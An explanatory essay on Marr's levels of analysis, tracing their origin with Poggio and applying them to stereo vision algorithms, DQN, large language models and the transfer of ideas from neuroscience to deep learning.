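# Marr's levels of analysis and the transfer of ideas from neuroscience to deep learning

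## The three levels and where they came from

Marr's levels of analysis are three ways of describing any system that processes information, whether a brain, a computer or a shop till. The computational level covers what the system computes and why, including its inputs and outputs and the constraints that make the problem solvable. The algorithmic level covers the representations the system uses and the procedure that turns input into output. The implementation level covers the physical parts, such as neurons or transistors, that carry out the procedure. David Marr (1945–1980), a British neuroscientist who spent his last years at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed the scheme with Tomaso Poggio, then a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen. Most people know it from Marr's book *Vision* (1982), published after his death.

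Researchers still use the scheme, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the systems behind today's chatbots. It is also useful for thinking about transfer, which is taking an idea from the study of brains and using it in an artificial system. A computer has no nerve cells, so a transfer always leaves out some of what the brain does, and whoever makes it needs to know whether the missing part mattered. That question is hard even to ask without separating the problem a brain solves from the procedure it follows and the cells it is made of.

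### The cash register

In *Vision*, Marr asked at the computational level what the goal of the computation is, why that goal is appropriate, and what logic underlies the strategy for reaching it. At the algorithmic level, he asked what representation the system uses for its input and output, and what algorithm transforms the input into the output. At the implementation level, he asked how physical parts realize that representation and algorithm. He illustrated the levels with the cash register at a supermarket checkout.

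The register computes addition, which maps pairs of numbers to single numbers, so (3, 4) goes to 7. Marr explained why it adds rather than multiplies by looking at what people expect of a bill. Buying nothing costs nothing, and adding nothing to a purchase doesn't change its price. The order in which goods reach the cashier doesn't affect the total, and neither does sorting them into two piles and paying for each separately. A customer who buys an item and returns it for a refund has spent nothing. Mathematically, these are the rules for zero, commutativity, associativity and inverses, and Marr called it a theorem that they define addition.

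That is slightly too strong, because other operations also obey all four rules. For example, the register could cube two prices, add the cubes and take the cube root, so that items at $3 and $4 come to about $4.50. One more rule that any shopper would accept, that *n* one-cent items cost *n* cents in total, leaves only addition, at least for prices in whole cents. The argument then works as Marr wanted. The constraints come from shopping, and they would be the same whatever the register was made of.

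The register's designer still has to choose a representation for the numbers and an algorithm for adding them. Marr chose the usual ones for registers, which are Arabic numerals and the school rule of adding from the rightmost digits and carrying when a column passes 9. To add 275 and 150, the register first adds 5 and 0 to get 5. It then adds 7 and 5 to get 12, writes 2 and carries 1. Finally, it adds 2, 1 and the carried 1 to get 4, so the total is 425.

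The choice of representation matters because each one makes some facts easy to see and others hard to see. Thirty-seven is 37 in decimal and 100101 in binary. Powers of ten are easy to recognize in decimal and powers of two in binary, while even simple multiplication is difficult in Roman numerals. The same representation may also allow several algorithms, some faster and some more tolerant of errors in the data.

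The last level is the machinery that carries out the algorithm. In a mechanical register, toothed wheels can hold the digits, and a wheel that turns past 9 moves the next wheel on by one. In an electronic register, wires and transistors do the carrying. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as either machine. Marr's more extravagant example was the standard procedure for never losing at tic-tac-toe. Many people had programmed it on ordinary computers, and W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built a machine for it out of Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set.

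Several algorithms can do the same computation, and several kinds of hardware can run the same algorithm. Philosophers call this multiple realizability. Marr described the three levels as coupled, "but only loosely", and concluded that the right level of explanation depends on the phenomenon. The afterimage that follows a glance at a light bulb is mainly explained by the eye's physical mechanisms. The Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations as one looks at it, can't be explained by physical mechanisms alone. Some network of cells in the brain must have two stable states, but the main fact to explain the flipping is that the flat drawing fits two different solid objects equally well.

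### From the fly to a theory of computation

Marr came to this view after becoming dissatisfied with his own earlier work. In 1969 he had published a theory that the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, is a memory for motor skills, in which each of its 15 million Purkinje cells could learn more than 200 patterns. In *Vision*, he wrote that the theory might well be correct but was unsatisfying because it did not explain how to program a mechanical arm. It suggested that such a program would need a large and rather simple memory, but did not explain why, or what the memory should contain. He had the same complaint about the discovery of cells in the visual system that respond to the sight of a hand, because it did not enable anyone to program a hand detector. So in 1973 he moved to MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, believing that the best way to find out what is difficult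 about a task is to try to do it.

Poggio came to the question through work on flies. His colleague Werner Reichardt had pioneered the study of how flies steer by sight in the late 1950s. *A look into the cockpit of the fly* recounts that Reichardt's group first measured how a fly's turns depend on what it sees, then derived algorithms from those measurements, and that biologists could trace parts of the algorithms to particular neurons only much later. *Computation of Sensory Information by the Visual System of the Fly* (Reichardt, 1985) lists the three levels of this programme as the overall input-output behaviour, the algorithms of the subsystems, and the nerve cells with their circuitry.

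The top level of the fly work was already mathematical. *Visual control of orientation behaviour in the fly* (Poggio and Reichardt, 1976) starts from an equation for the fly's steering and concludes that the neurons between its eyes and its flight muscles must perform two main computations. One extracts a pattern's position in the visual field, which enters the equation as $D(\psi)$, where $\psi$ is the pattern's angle from the direction of flight. The other extracts the pattern's movement, which enters as $r(\psi)\dot{\psi}$, where $\dot{\psi}$ is the rate at which the angle changes.

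Poggio visited MIT for three months in 1976, and he and Marr spent part of that spring discussing how to understand a complex system, starting from the fly group's three levels. Poggio writes in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised* (2012) that Marr insisted on replacing the behaviour level with a level of computation, and that he himself came to agree. At the behaviour level, a steering equation can predict every turn a fly makes without identifying the problem that the turns solve or showing that this way of turning solves it well. Marr wanted the top level to do both, because he objected that the neuroscience of his day described the behaviour of cells and of people without explaining it. Poggio was still discussing a drawback of the replacement in 2021, in *From Marr's Vision to the Problem of Human Intelligence*, where he noted that he and Reichardt had wanted biologists to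 study all the levels at once.

Neither Marr nor Poggio claimed to have invented the general idea. *Marr's Approach to Vision* (Poggio, 1981) credited Herbert Simon and especially Leon Harmon with similar earlier views. Marr and Poggio added a demand for a rigorous theory at the top level, for particular tasks such as judging depth from two eyes.

### Four levels and the Fourier transform

Marr and Poggio (1976) first described the levels jointly in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, an MIT memo dated May. They listed four levels and called them "nearly independent". Marr (1976) spelled them out in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, a working paper from that August. The top level is the theory of the overall computation, and the second is the algorithm. The third consists of mechanisms, by which Marr meant working parts such as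 adders, multipliers, and memories searchable by address or by content. The bottom level consists of basic components such as transistors, diodes, neurons, and synapses.

His illustration was the Fourier transform, a calculation that takes a signal and finds how much of each frequency it contains. Given a recorded chord, for example, it recovers the notes. For a signal of $N$ samples $x_0, \dots, x_{N-1}$, the amount of frequency $k$ is

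$$X_k = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n \, e^{-2\pi i k n / N}.$$

This formula belongs to the computational level. It fixes which output goes with which input and leaves open how anyone should obtain it.

Following the formula literally takes about $N^2$ multiplications, or roughly a million for 1,024 samples. The Fast Fourier Transform, an algorithm that James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, needs only about 5,000. It splits the samples into the even-numbered and the odd-numbered, transforms each half, and combines the results. Each half is transformed by the same method, with further splitting until single samples remain. Marr classed it as a serial algorithm, one that works step by step. It suits a machine with fast digital memory, adders and multipliers, because it must store and retrieve intermediate results.

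The Fourier transform can also be computed optically, with a laser and photographic plates. If laser light passes through a plate that carries an image and then through a lens, the light in the lens's focal plane forms the two-dimensional Fourier transform of the image. Each point there collects light from the whole plate, so every frequency appears at once, with no intermediate sums and nowhere to store them. The optical method and the Fast Fourier Transform used on digital processors perform the same computation, but neither would be useful on the other's hardware.

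From cases like this, Marr and Poggio concluded that "in general" the problem determines the nature of the computation, the mechanisms depend on the available hardware, and the algorithm depends on both the problem and the available mechanisms. This is best read as a strong tendency, since more than one algorithm often suits the same problem and mechanisms.

What the algorithm depends on matters most for transfer. An algorithm found in a brain depends partly on the problem and partly on what neurons do well, and a machine may share the first but not the second. Marr gave an example of the second influence in *Vision*. Nerve fibres grow individually and in three dimensions, so a brain can easily form many connections, and it has around ten thousand times as many connections as cells. Conventional circuits confine their wiring more or less to two dimensions and have about as many connections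 as gates, so engineers often did better with serial methods where a brain could use parallel ones.

### How four levels became three

The number of levels took a few years to settle. Marr (1977), in *Representing Visual Information*, used only two, what a system computes and why, and how it does so, and illustrated them with the Fourier transform again. By 1981 Poggio was listing computational theory, algorithm and implementation, with the warning that these were "not hard and fast divisions". *Vision* has the same three. Side by side, the lists show which levels merged:

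| Fly research | Marr and Poggio, 1976 | Marr, 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour of the whole animal | Nature of the computation | Computational theory |
| Algorithms | Algorithms | Representation and algorithm |
| Cells and circuits | Mechanisms | Hardware implementation |
| | Hardware | |

Mechanisms and hardware became the single level of implementation. Poggio's 2012 list, which adds learning and evolution above the computational level, also groups hardware, circuits and components on one line. The merger makes the scheme easier to remember but hides a useful distinction. In the 1976 version, an algorithm depends on the available mechanisms, but one can build a mechanism such as an adder from transistors, relays or toothed wheels. A machine that uses an algorithm from the brain may therefore need, for example, a memory it can search by content, but that memory need not consist of neurons.

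### Neurons and deep networks

A neuron is a nerve cell that collects signals from other cells, mostly on branching fibres called dendrites, and sends its own signal down a single long fibre, the axon. This signal, called a spike or action potential, is an electrical pulse about a thousandth of a second long that regenerates itself as it travels and so arrives at full strength. A neuron either fires a spike or does not, so the number and timing of its spikes carry the information. The axon meets other cells at synapses. At most synapses, an arriving spike releases a chemical that makes the receiving cell either more or less likely to fire. The strength of this effect varies between synapses and changes with experience, and most neuroscientists think these changes are a main basis of learning.

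A deep network is a program loosely modeled on this arrangement. Its nodes, or units, stand for neurons and the links between them for synapses, but the primer in *Deep social neuroscience* points out that the signals are numbers instead of electrochemical events. Each unit multiplies each input by the weight of its link, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. According to *Deep learning for computational biology*, the most popular function turns negative sums into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. For example, with inputs 2 and 3, weights 0.5 and −1, and no bias, the sum is −2, so the unit outputs 0. Units are arranged in layers, each feeding the next, and "deep" refers to the number of layers between input and output.

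The designer of a network specifies its architecture, objective and learning rule, which *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* treats as the central components of the design. The architecture is the units and their pattern of connections, fixed before training. The objective, also called the loss or the reward, is the quantity that training minimizes or maximizes. For a network that labels photographs, it might measure how far the network's answers fall from the correct labels. The learning rule is the procedure that changes the weights with experience. In most deep networks, it works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times for millions or billions of weights. Ku and colleagues observe that people define the training objective explicitly, but the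 network acquires its algorithms and representations in training, so researchers have to infer them, much as psychologists do with the mind.

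## Describing a system at each level: stereo vision and a deep network

A cash register is easy to describe at all three levels because people designed it. Stereo vision, the ability to judge depth by comparing the views from two eyes, is harder to describe because nobody designed it. Marr and Poggio proposed two theories of it in the 1970s, which share a computational level but have different algorithms. Deep networks are difficult to describe because of training.

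### The problem of matching two images

Each eye sees the world from a slightly different place, so a raised finger seems to jump sideways against the wall behind it when the viewer closes one eye and then the other. Disparity is the difference between a feature's positions in the two images. It depends on how far away the feature is, so a brain or a machine can estimate depth by measuring disparity.

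*Cooperative Computation of Stereo Disparity* (Marr and Poggio, 1976) divides the measurement into three steps: picking a location on a surface in one image, finding the same location in the other image, and measuring the difference. The second step is the hard one. Suppose each eye sees a row of four identical dots. Any dot on the left could match any dot on the right, so there are 16 possible matches. Only four are correct, and the other 12 are called "false targets".

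Béla Julesz showed in 1960 that people can see depth without first recognizing an object, such as the teapot, in both images and comparing its positions. He used pairs of pictures called random-dot stereograms. To make a pair, he filled a square with random dots, copied it, shifted a central patch of the copy a little to one side, and filled the gap with fresh dots. Either picture alone looks like noise, with no object to recognize, but when each eye sees one of them, the patch stands out at a different depth from its surroundings.

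The images alone don't determine which matches are right. Pairing the four dots in order, first with first and so on, fits a row of dots side by side. Pairing them in reverse, first with fourth and second with third, also uses every dot exactly once, and fits four dots receding in a line from the viewer. Marr and Poggio took the missing information from two facts about physical surfaces.

The first fact is that a point on a surface has only one position in space at any one time. This gives the uniqueness rule, that each item in each image has at most one disparity. The second fact is that matter is cohesive and forms objects whose surfaces are generally smooth compared with their distance from the viewer. Depth therefore changes gradually across most of an image and jumps only at the edges of objects, which take up little of the image. This gives the continuity rule, that disparity varies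 smoothly almost everywhere. Continuity favours pairing the dots in order, which gives all four the same disparity. In the reversed pairing, disparity changes by two dot-spacings from each dot to the next.

The rules only hold for items that mark a definite place on a surface. The brightness at a single point may not do this. Marr and Poggio gave the example of a goldfish in a bowl, where many points in the image receive light from both the glass and the fish. A sharp change in brightness can usually be assigned to one surface, because it comes from the fish, the bowl or a reflection. The computation should therefore take edges and markings as input instead of raw brightness values.

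At the computational level, the inputs are two lists of markings with their positions, and the output is a disparity for each marking. Two facts about surfaces explain why the output is usually correct. This description is complete without any reference to neurons, and a robot with two cameras would need the same rules.

### The 1976 algorithm, worked by hand

To turn the rules into a procedure, Marr and Poggio laid out all possible matches on a grid. For one-dimensional images, each row stands for a position in the left image and each column for a position in the right image. The cell at each crossing represents a possible match and is either on (1) or off (0). Cells in the same row or column represent alternative matches for the same marking, so they inhibit each other, which implements uniqueness. Cells along the same diagonal have the same disparity, so they excite each other, which implements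 continuity. For ordinary two-dimensional images, the excitation spreads over a small disc of cells with the same disparity.

All the cells update together, by the rule

$$C^{(n+1)}_{xyd} = \sigma\left( \sum_{S(xyd)} C^{(n)}_{x'y'd'} - \varepsilon \sum_{O(xyd)} C^{(n)}_{x'y'd'} + C^{(0)}_{xyd} \right).$$

Here $C^{(n)}_{xyd}$ is the state, after $n$ rounds, of the cell for position $(x, y)$ and disparity $d$. $S(xyd)$ is its excitatory neighbourhood, the nearby cells with the same disparity. $O(xyd)$ is its inhibitory neighbourhood, the cells on the same two lines of sight. The constant $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of inhibition. The last term is the cell's starting state, which is 1 if the two images have matching marks there. Including it in every round keeps the result dependent on the images. In the simplest version, $\sigma$ is a threshold, so the cell turns on if the total is high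 enough and off otherwise.

The four-dot example is small enough to work by hand. Let the excitatory neighbourhood reach two steps along the diagonal in each direction, let $\varepsilon$ be 1/3, and let a cell turn on when its total exceeds 1.5. (These values keep the arithmetic simple.) All the dots look alike, so all 16 cells start on. Every cell has three rivals in its row and three in its column, which cost it 6 × 1/3 = 2. The cell that matches L2 with R2 has three supporters within reach on its diagonal, so its total is 3 − 2 + 1 = 2. The cell for L1 and R1 has only two within reach, so it gets 2 − 2 + 1 = 1. The totals for the first round are:

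| | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| L2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| L3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| L4 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the two middle cells on the main diagonal pass the threshold. The network has removed all 12 false targets, but also two correct matches, L1–R1 and L4–R4.

The second round turns L1–R1 and L4–R4 back on. Each now has two active supporters and no active rivals, so its total is 2 − 0 + 1 = 3. The two middle cells support each other and get 1 − 0 + 1 = 2. No false target has any support, because both active cells lie on the main diagonal, so none can total more than 1. After two rounds, only the four correct cells are on. Another round changes nothing, because each correct cell then totals at least 3, while each false one has two active rivals and totals 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

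Marr and Poggio called such an algorithm cooperative because local interactions alone produce a consistent global answer. The example also shows how much the answer depends on the rules. If the four dots actually receded in a line, the network would still output a row of dots side by side.

For full-size stereograms, Marr and Poggio set the threshold at 3 and $\varepsilon$ at 2, with an excitatory disc five cells across and seven possible disparities. At a dot density of 50%, the network started out disordered and had settled into the correct stack of squares by round 14. At a density of 5%, it needed a threshold that adjusted to the overall level of activity, and it filled in the blank areas between the dots.

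The mathematics behind the network was less secure than its results. The 1976 paper reported an analysis showing that the process converges on random-dot stereograms, and Marr, Palm and Poggio followed it with a probabilistic treatment in *Analysis of a Cooperative Stereo Algorithm*. In *Design of Cooperative Networks*, an MIT working paper, Marroquin objected that nobody had yet found a rigorous proof. He kept the same constraints but used a different procedure, which selects only the best-supported disparity at each point. He proved that this version converges quickly to the right answer on stereograms made of flat patches, if no dense clusters of false matches lie along the patches' borders.

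The network can also run on different hardware. Marr and Poggio simulated it on a digital computer. Mahowald and Delbrück, in *Cooperative Stereo Matching Using Static and Dynamic Image Features*, built it as an analog chip that matches two one-dimensional images in real time. Each cell is an electrical node where currents add up, and resistive connections between nodes with the same disparity provide the excitation. The chip tolerates mismatches between its transistors because each decision depends on many cells. Mahowald and Delbrück also made a small change to the algorithm. The original equation inhibits a cell by subtracting a fixed amount for each rival, but on the chip the strongest node on a line of sight suppresses the rest.

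### Same rules, new algorithm

Marr and Poggio derived the network from the problem, without assuming that the brain uses it. If the brain did use it, they expected physiologists to find four things:

- many neurons, each sharply tuned to a particular disparity and largely indifferent to what kind of marking it responds to;
- an arrangement of these neurons in layers, stripes or columns by disparity;
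- mutual excitation within each layer;
- mutual inhibition between layers, along the two lines of sight.

The first question to settle was whether the brain has many narrow disparity layers or only about three broad pools, for points nearer than where the eyes are aimed, farther away, and at about the same distance. Marr and Poggio thought the evidence was not yet decisive.

Three years later, in *A computational theory of human stereo vision*, Marr and Poggio (1979) argued against the network as a theory of human vision, listing several findings that it failed to explain. Eye movements seem to matter in human stereo vision, while the network can in principle solve a stereogram without them. Some people still see depth when one of the images is 15% larger than the other. Fusion also survives severe blurring of one image, which suggests that the brain compares coarse and fine versions of the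 images separately. Without eye movements, people can fuse only a small range of disparities, about 6 to 18 minutes of arc (a minute is a sixtieth of a degree). This range seemed too small to need elaborate machinery for rejecting false targets. Other evidence favoured a few broad pools of disparity detectors.

The new algorithm mostly avoids false targets instead of weeding them out:

1. It filters each image at four degrees of coarseness.
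2. In each filtered image it finds the zero-crossings, the places where the filtered value changes sign, which roughly correspond to edges. It also finds the ends of lines.
3. It matches zero-crossings of the same sign between the two images, searching only a limited range.
4. Coarse matches guide the eyes until the remaining disparity is small enough for the finer filters.
5. It stores each result in a memory that Marr called the 2½-D sketch, a map of the depth and orientation of visible surfaces.

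A limited search is enough because a coarse filter leaves few zero-crossings, rarely close together. Let $w$ be the width of the filter's central region. If the true disparity is less than $w/2$, searching that far in each direction finds the correct match and no others about 95% of the time. Searching out to $w$ leaves about half the matches ambiguous, usually between one nearer candidate and one farther one. The algorithm then picks the candidate on the same side as the neighbouring unambiguous matches.

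Both papers state the two rules in almost the same words, but the 1979 algorithm uses them differently. It relies on uniqueness to accept a match without further checks when there is only one candidate. It relies on continuity when it uses neighbouring matches to settle an ambiguous one, and when it assumes that a coarse match will bring the fine details around it into range. Eric Grimson's implementation of the 1979 algorithm appeared reliable on pairs of natural images, which nobody had shown for the cooperative networks.

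The new algorithm also called for different neurons. The 1976 network needs many narrow layers, whereas the 1979 theory predicts at least two broad pools for each size of filter. Finding pools would therefore be evidence against the cooperative network, but not against uniqueness or continuity. Marr and Poggio graded their new predictions by importance, giving three stars to any whose failure would disprove the theory. Several predictions about what people see got three stars, but none about neurons did. They explained that their physiological predictions were more speculative because a process can usually be implemented in several ways. They also allowed that if people can fuse disparities well beyond $w$, something like the 1976 cooperative network could be at work within each filter size.

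### DQN, the Atari player

DQN (deep Q-network) is a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari video games from the screen image and the score. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (Hamrick and Mohamed, 2020) uses it as the first case study in applying Marr's levels to modern AI.

At the computational level, they described its goal as efficiently choosing actions that maximize reward, given what it observes. The Bellman equation expresses this mathematically. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the total future reward that a player can expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and playing perfectly from then on, with later rewards counting for less. Then

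$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right],$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next situation, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that discounts the future. A player that knew $Q^*$ would only have to pick the action with the highest value. Like the formula for the Fourier transform, the equation fixes the right answer without giving a way to find it.

Hamrick and Mohamed place Q-learning at the algorithmic level. It improves an estimate of these values one step of play at a time. Suppose the current estimate for an action is 5. The player takes the action, earns 1 point, and arrives in a situation whose best action has an estimated value of 10. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, this step gives a target of 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, which is 5 above the current estimate. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way to the target, to 5.5. Several other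 algorithms, such as SARSA, have the same goal.

Hamrick and Mohamed put the rest under implementation, including the network's architecture, the method of adjusting its weights, the target network (a second network that supplies the values to learn from) and the replay buffer. The replay buffer stores past moments of play, each with its situation, action, reward and next situation. DQN trains on random samples from this buffer while it continues to play.

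There is a good case for placing replay at the algorithmic level instead. The buffer determines the system's representation of its past and the procedure for when to use those memories again. It also affects what the network learns, since DQN plays much worse without it. Two engineers could write the same replay in different programming languages for different chips, so it doesn't belong at the implementation level, which Marr reserved for physical realization.

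Hamrick and Mohamed's choice follows from their broader definition of implementation, which includes realization in software. It also suits their question. Someone comparing Q-learning with SARSA can treat replay as a way of supplying Q-learning with data, because Q-learning works on simpler problems without it. But for someone asking what DQN does with its experience, or whether a brain does something similar, replay is part of the answer and belongs in the algorithm. Hamrick and Mohamed expected readers to disagree with some of their classifications and welcomed the disagreement because it exposes unstated assumptions.

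They showed the value of this with a common criticism of DQN, that it doesn't really know what a paddle or a ball is in the game Breakout. At the computational level, the criticism is that the system has the wrong goal, because its only goal is a high score. The remedy is to add discovering objects to the objective, and the criticism isn't about deep learning. At the implementation level, the criticism is that this type of network is poor at representing separate objects, and the remedy is a different network. Without this distinction, two people could argue about DQN and objects for a long time without noticing that they were making different criticisms.

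Hamrick and Mohamed then analysed DQN's visual network as a separate system. Its computational goal is to turn an image into a compact description that stays the same when things move across the screen. Its algorithm is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image. Its implementation concerns how to run those filters efficiently on one or more processors. The convolutional network is therefore at the implementation level for DQN as a whole, but at the algorithmic level for its visual network. Analysing the visual network separately also raises a new question about the design, because a description that ignores position suits naming an object but not locating it.

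A component's level can depend on the question being asked, even when the system stays the same. *The New Associationism* (2026) treats both the architecture and the training algorithm as implementational because its subject is the general structure of learning in today's AI. It sets aside whether human brains contain anything like a transformer, the kind of network behind most chatbots. For someone trying to build a better transformer, the same details would be algorithmic. It is sensible to name the system and the question before assigning anything to a level, because there is then usually a right answer, or at least a useful disagreement.

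### Where learning fits

Marr and Poggio worked out the uniqueness and continuity constraints themselves and built them into their network's connections. A deep network has to learn such constraints from examples, which leaves open which of Marr's levels learning belongs to.

Poggio put learning and evolution at the top of his 2012 list because an engineer who knows how to train a system to recognize objects can build one without understanding which algorithms or constraints it uses. He wrote that one could argue that describing how a system learns and what it assumes at the start is deeper and more useful than describing what it has learned. Similarly, someone who knew how to evolve learning systems wouldn't need to understand each one. He still thought full scientific understanding requires all the levels.

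Poggio's account of the visual cortex shows what an explanation at the level of learning might look like. He estimated that changes of position, rotation and size give a single object at least $10^8$ distinguishable images. By comparison, there are probably no more than 100 to 1,000 distinguishable types of dog. A brain that first learned to discount these changes could then learn a new face from about one example instead of $10^8$. On this theory, the visual cortex has many layers because they make later learning easier. In the same paper, Poggio called deep networks "likely to be just a distraction", but a deep network called AlexNet won the leading image-recognition contest that autumn.

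The paper ends with two objections from colleagues. Keith Nishihara pointed out that learning has a computational theory, algorithms and mechanisms of its own. He suggested two columns, one for a visual skill such as stereo and one for learning, each with all three levels. Joel Leibo asked whether evolution might simply be one kind of learning algorithm, in which case the two new levels would be different answers to a question at the algorithmic level. He also couldn't see how anyone could completely describe a complex system at a "learning" level, as one can at Marr's levels.

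Leibo's objection seems right. Someone who learns that a system was trained knows how it came to work but still doesn't know what it computes. Nishihara's two columns reflect the importance of learning without changing what a level is. Poggio himself called any complete list of levels arbitrary and acknowledged that other revisions might be logically better than his own.

In 2019, Blake Richards, Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues proposed a different scheme, in which neuroscientists describe a brain, like a deep network, by its objective, learning rule and architecture. In *If deep learning is the answer, then what is the question?* (2020), Saxe, Nelli and Summerfield explain that researchers using this approach specify those three things and let the detailed computation emerge in training. They no longer assume in advance what each neuron is for.

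The scheme fits quite well into Nishihara's column for learning, with the objective at the computational level and the learning rule at the algorithmic level. The architecture fits less neatly because it both shapes learning and remains part of the finished network.

The scheme also leaves out the data. *Beyond the reducing valve* lists training data as a fourth thing designers can vary, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that the structure of natural data must somehow enter any theory of these networks. In Marr's terms, data is one of the main ways constraints enter a network. A network trained on pairs of photographs could learn something like the continuity rule without anyone specifying it, because most surfaces in photographs are smooth. If a network with the same objective, learning rule and architecture were trained on pure noise, it would have no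 smooth surfaces to learn from.

Saxe and colleagues had a more basic worry, that the scheme gives neuroscientists little guidance. If computations simply emerge from optimization, it is hard to know what to test except one design after another. They saw more promise in simplified networks whose learning can be analyzed mathematically. For example, children learn to tell animals from plants before they can tell roses from daisies. These networks also learn broad distinctions before fine ones, and the analysis shows that this order comes from the statistics of the examples. This explains something about the process of learning, even if nobody can interpret the finished network.

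### The training process and the trained network

The two columns also clear up a confusion about DQN. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, noted that Hamrick and Mohamed had analysed the process that trains the network. Q-learning is an algorithm for changing weights, so describing it doesn't explain how a trained DQN tracks the ball, or whether it represents a ball at all. Davies and Khakzar argued that without a way to interpret the network's internals, one can only say trivially that its representations are lists of numbers and its algorithm is to run the network from input to output.

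The table below separates the two for a large language model, which trains mainly by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in existing text.

| Level | Training process | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Find weights that make next-token predictions as accurate as possible | Given a text, predict what comes next |
| Algorithmic | Backpropagation, which works out how each weight affected the error, followed by small changes to the weights | The representations and procedures that training produced |
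| Implementation | The training software and the chips it runs on | The model's units and circuits, and the chips that run them |

Filling in the last column takes research, and Ku and colleagues show how to go about it one level at a time.

At the computational level, a description of a language model starts from its training objective. A system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood ought to be irrelevant. Tests of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, supported this prediction. When counting the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if the answer was 29, presumably because people write 30 more often. It decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the message was a likely sentence and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely string of words.

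These results show why the choice of computational description matters. Describing GPT-4 as a system that predicts text gives a reason for 29 to be harder than 30, while describing it as a system that counts does not. Newer models may well count better, but experimenters can still test two descriptions of what a system computes by looking for mistakes that one predicts and the other doesn't.

At the algorithmic level, Ku and colleagues borrow methods from psychology. Models that handle both images and text can easily find an object that stands out by a single feature. When the target is a combination of features, such as a red circle among red squares and blue circles, they do worse as clutter increases, and they sometimes attach one object's colour to another's shape. People make similar mistakes when they take in many objects at once, which suggests that the models also process the objects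 in parallel, with representations that share features. This kind of evidence is indirect, but it requires no access to the models' internals.

At the implementation level, researchers examine the network's internal activity. In activation patching, they replace the activity at one place in the network with activity from another run and see whether the output changes. This method helped to identify induction heads, components that help a model pick up patterns from its input text. Ku and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. They treat an artificial neuron as if it were a physical component, although it is software running on a chip.

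A description at one level also does not determine the descriptions at the others. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) makes this point about symbolic systems, such as grammars and programming languages, which work by explicit rules. A network that learns to approximate such a system can behave much as the rules prescribe without containing them. The rules may then correctly describe the problem the network solves but not the procedure it uses. Similarly, uniqueness and continuity describe what both stereo algorithms achieve, but only the 1976 network has a separate connection for each conflict between matches.

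### Questions for each level

These questions can be asked of a brain, a program or a trained network. The first row comes before the levels because the other answers depend on it.

| | Questions |
|---|---|
| System and purpose | Which system is this, and where does it end? Is it the process that learns or the result of learning? What does the description need to explain? |
| Computational | What are the inputs and outputs? What makes an output right, or better than another? Which facts about the world or the data make the problem solvable, and when do they fail? |
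| Algorithmic | What does the system represent, and in what form? Which steps does it take, in what order, and what does it store between them? Which mistakes or delays would distinguish this procedure from a rival? |
| Implementation | Which parts carry out each step? What do those parts do easily, and what do they do badly? What happens to the output when someone changes or removes one of them? |

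## Why an idea can move without its hardware, and when it cannot

Once someone has described part of a brain at the three levels, the case for moving it into a machine takes four premises:

1. One can state a computation without choosing a procedure for it.
2. One can state an algorithm without naming any physical parts.
3. Any device that can hold an algorithm's representations and perform its steps can run it.
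4. A programmable computer can do both for any procedure that someone can write out in full, given enough time and memory.

Because of multiple realizability, an engineer can in principle keep the brain's computation and find a new algorithm for it, or keep the algorithm too and run it on a chip. This does not guarantee that the result will run fast enough to be useful, or that anyone can fully describe what the brain does.

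### Moving a computation, moving an algorithm

Eye control is a simple case where only the computation needs to transfer. To hold the eyes on a new target, the brain must send the eye muscles a position signal, but the signals it starts from encode velocity. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, describe a circuit in the brainstem of cats, monkeys and goldfish that converts velocity into position by integration, or adding up velocity over time. An eye that turns at 20 degrees per second for a tenth of a second has moved 2 degrees. Integration is the right computation because the change in the eye's position is the integral of its velocity.

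A camera on a motor obeys the same relation, so its controller needs the same computation. An engineer can write one line of code that multiplies velocity by the time step and adds the result to a stored number. The brain's method is more elaborate because a single neuron's activity fades within a fraction of a second, so the circuit has to keep renewing it. The engineer has no reason to copy this renewal, since digital memory doesn't fade.

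In other cases the algorithm moves as well. A sound from the left reaches the left ear first, by up to about 0.7 milliseconds in people. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed that nerve fibres delay the signals from the two ears by different amounts, and that certain neurons respond most when both signals arrive together, so the neuron that responds most indicates the sound's direction. Pillow (2024), in *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework*, counts this as a success for starting from the problem, because Jeffress proposed the algorithm long before anyone had evidence of such circuits. A program can do much the same by sliding one ear's recording along the other and keeping the offset that gives the best match. Offsets in memory replace the nerve delays, and the rest of the algorithm hardly changes.

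In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues at DeepMind set out to borrow the brain's algorithms, architectures, functions and representations, which they matched roughly to Marr's top two levels. They considered the physical mechanisms "less relevant" and called biological plausibility "a guide, not a strict requirement". They contrasted their approach with the Blue Brain Project and neuromorphic computing, which try to reproduce the specifics of neural circuits. They argued that staying at the top two levels lets engineers use whatever silicon does well.

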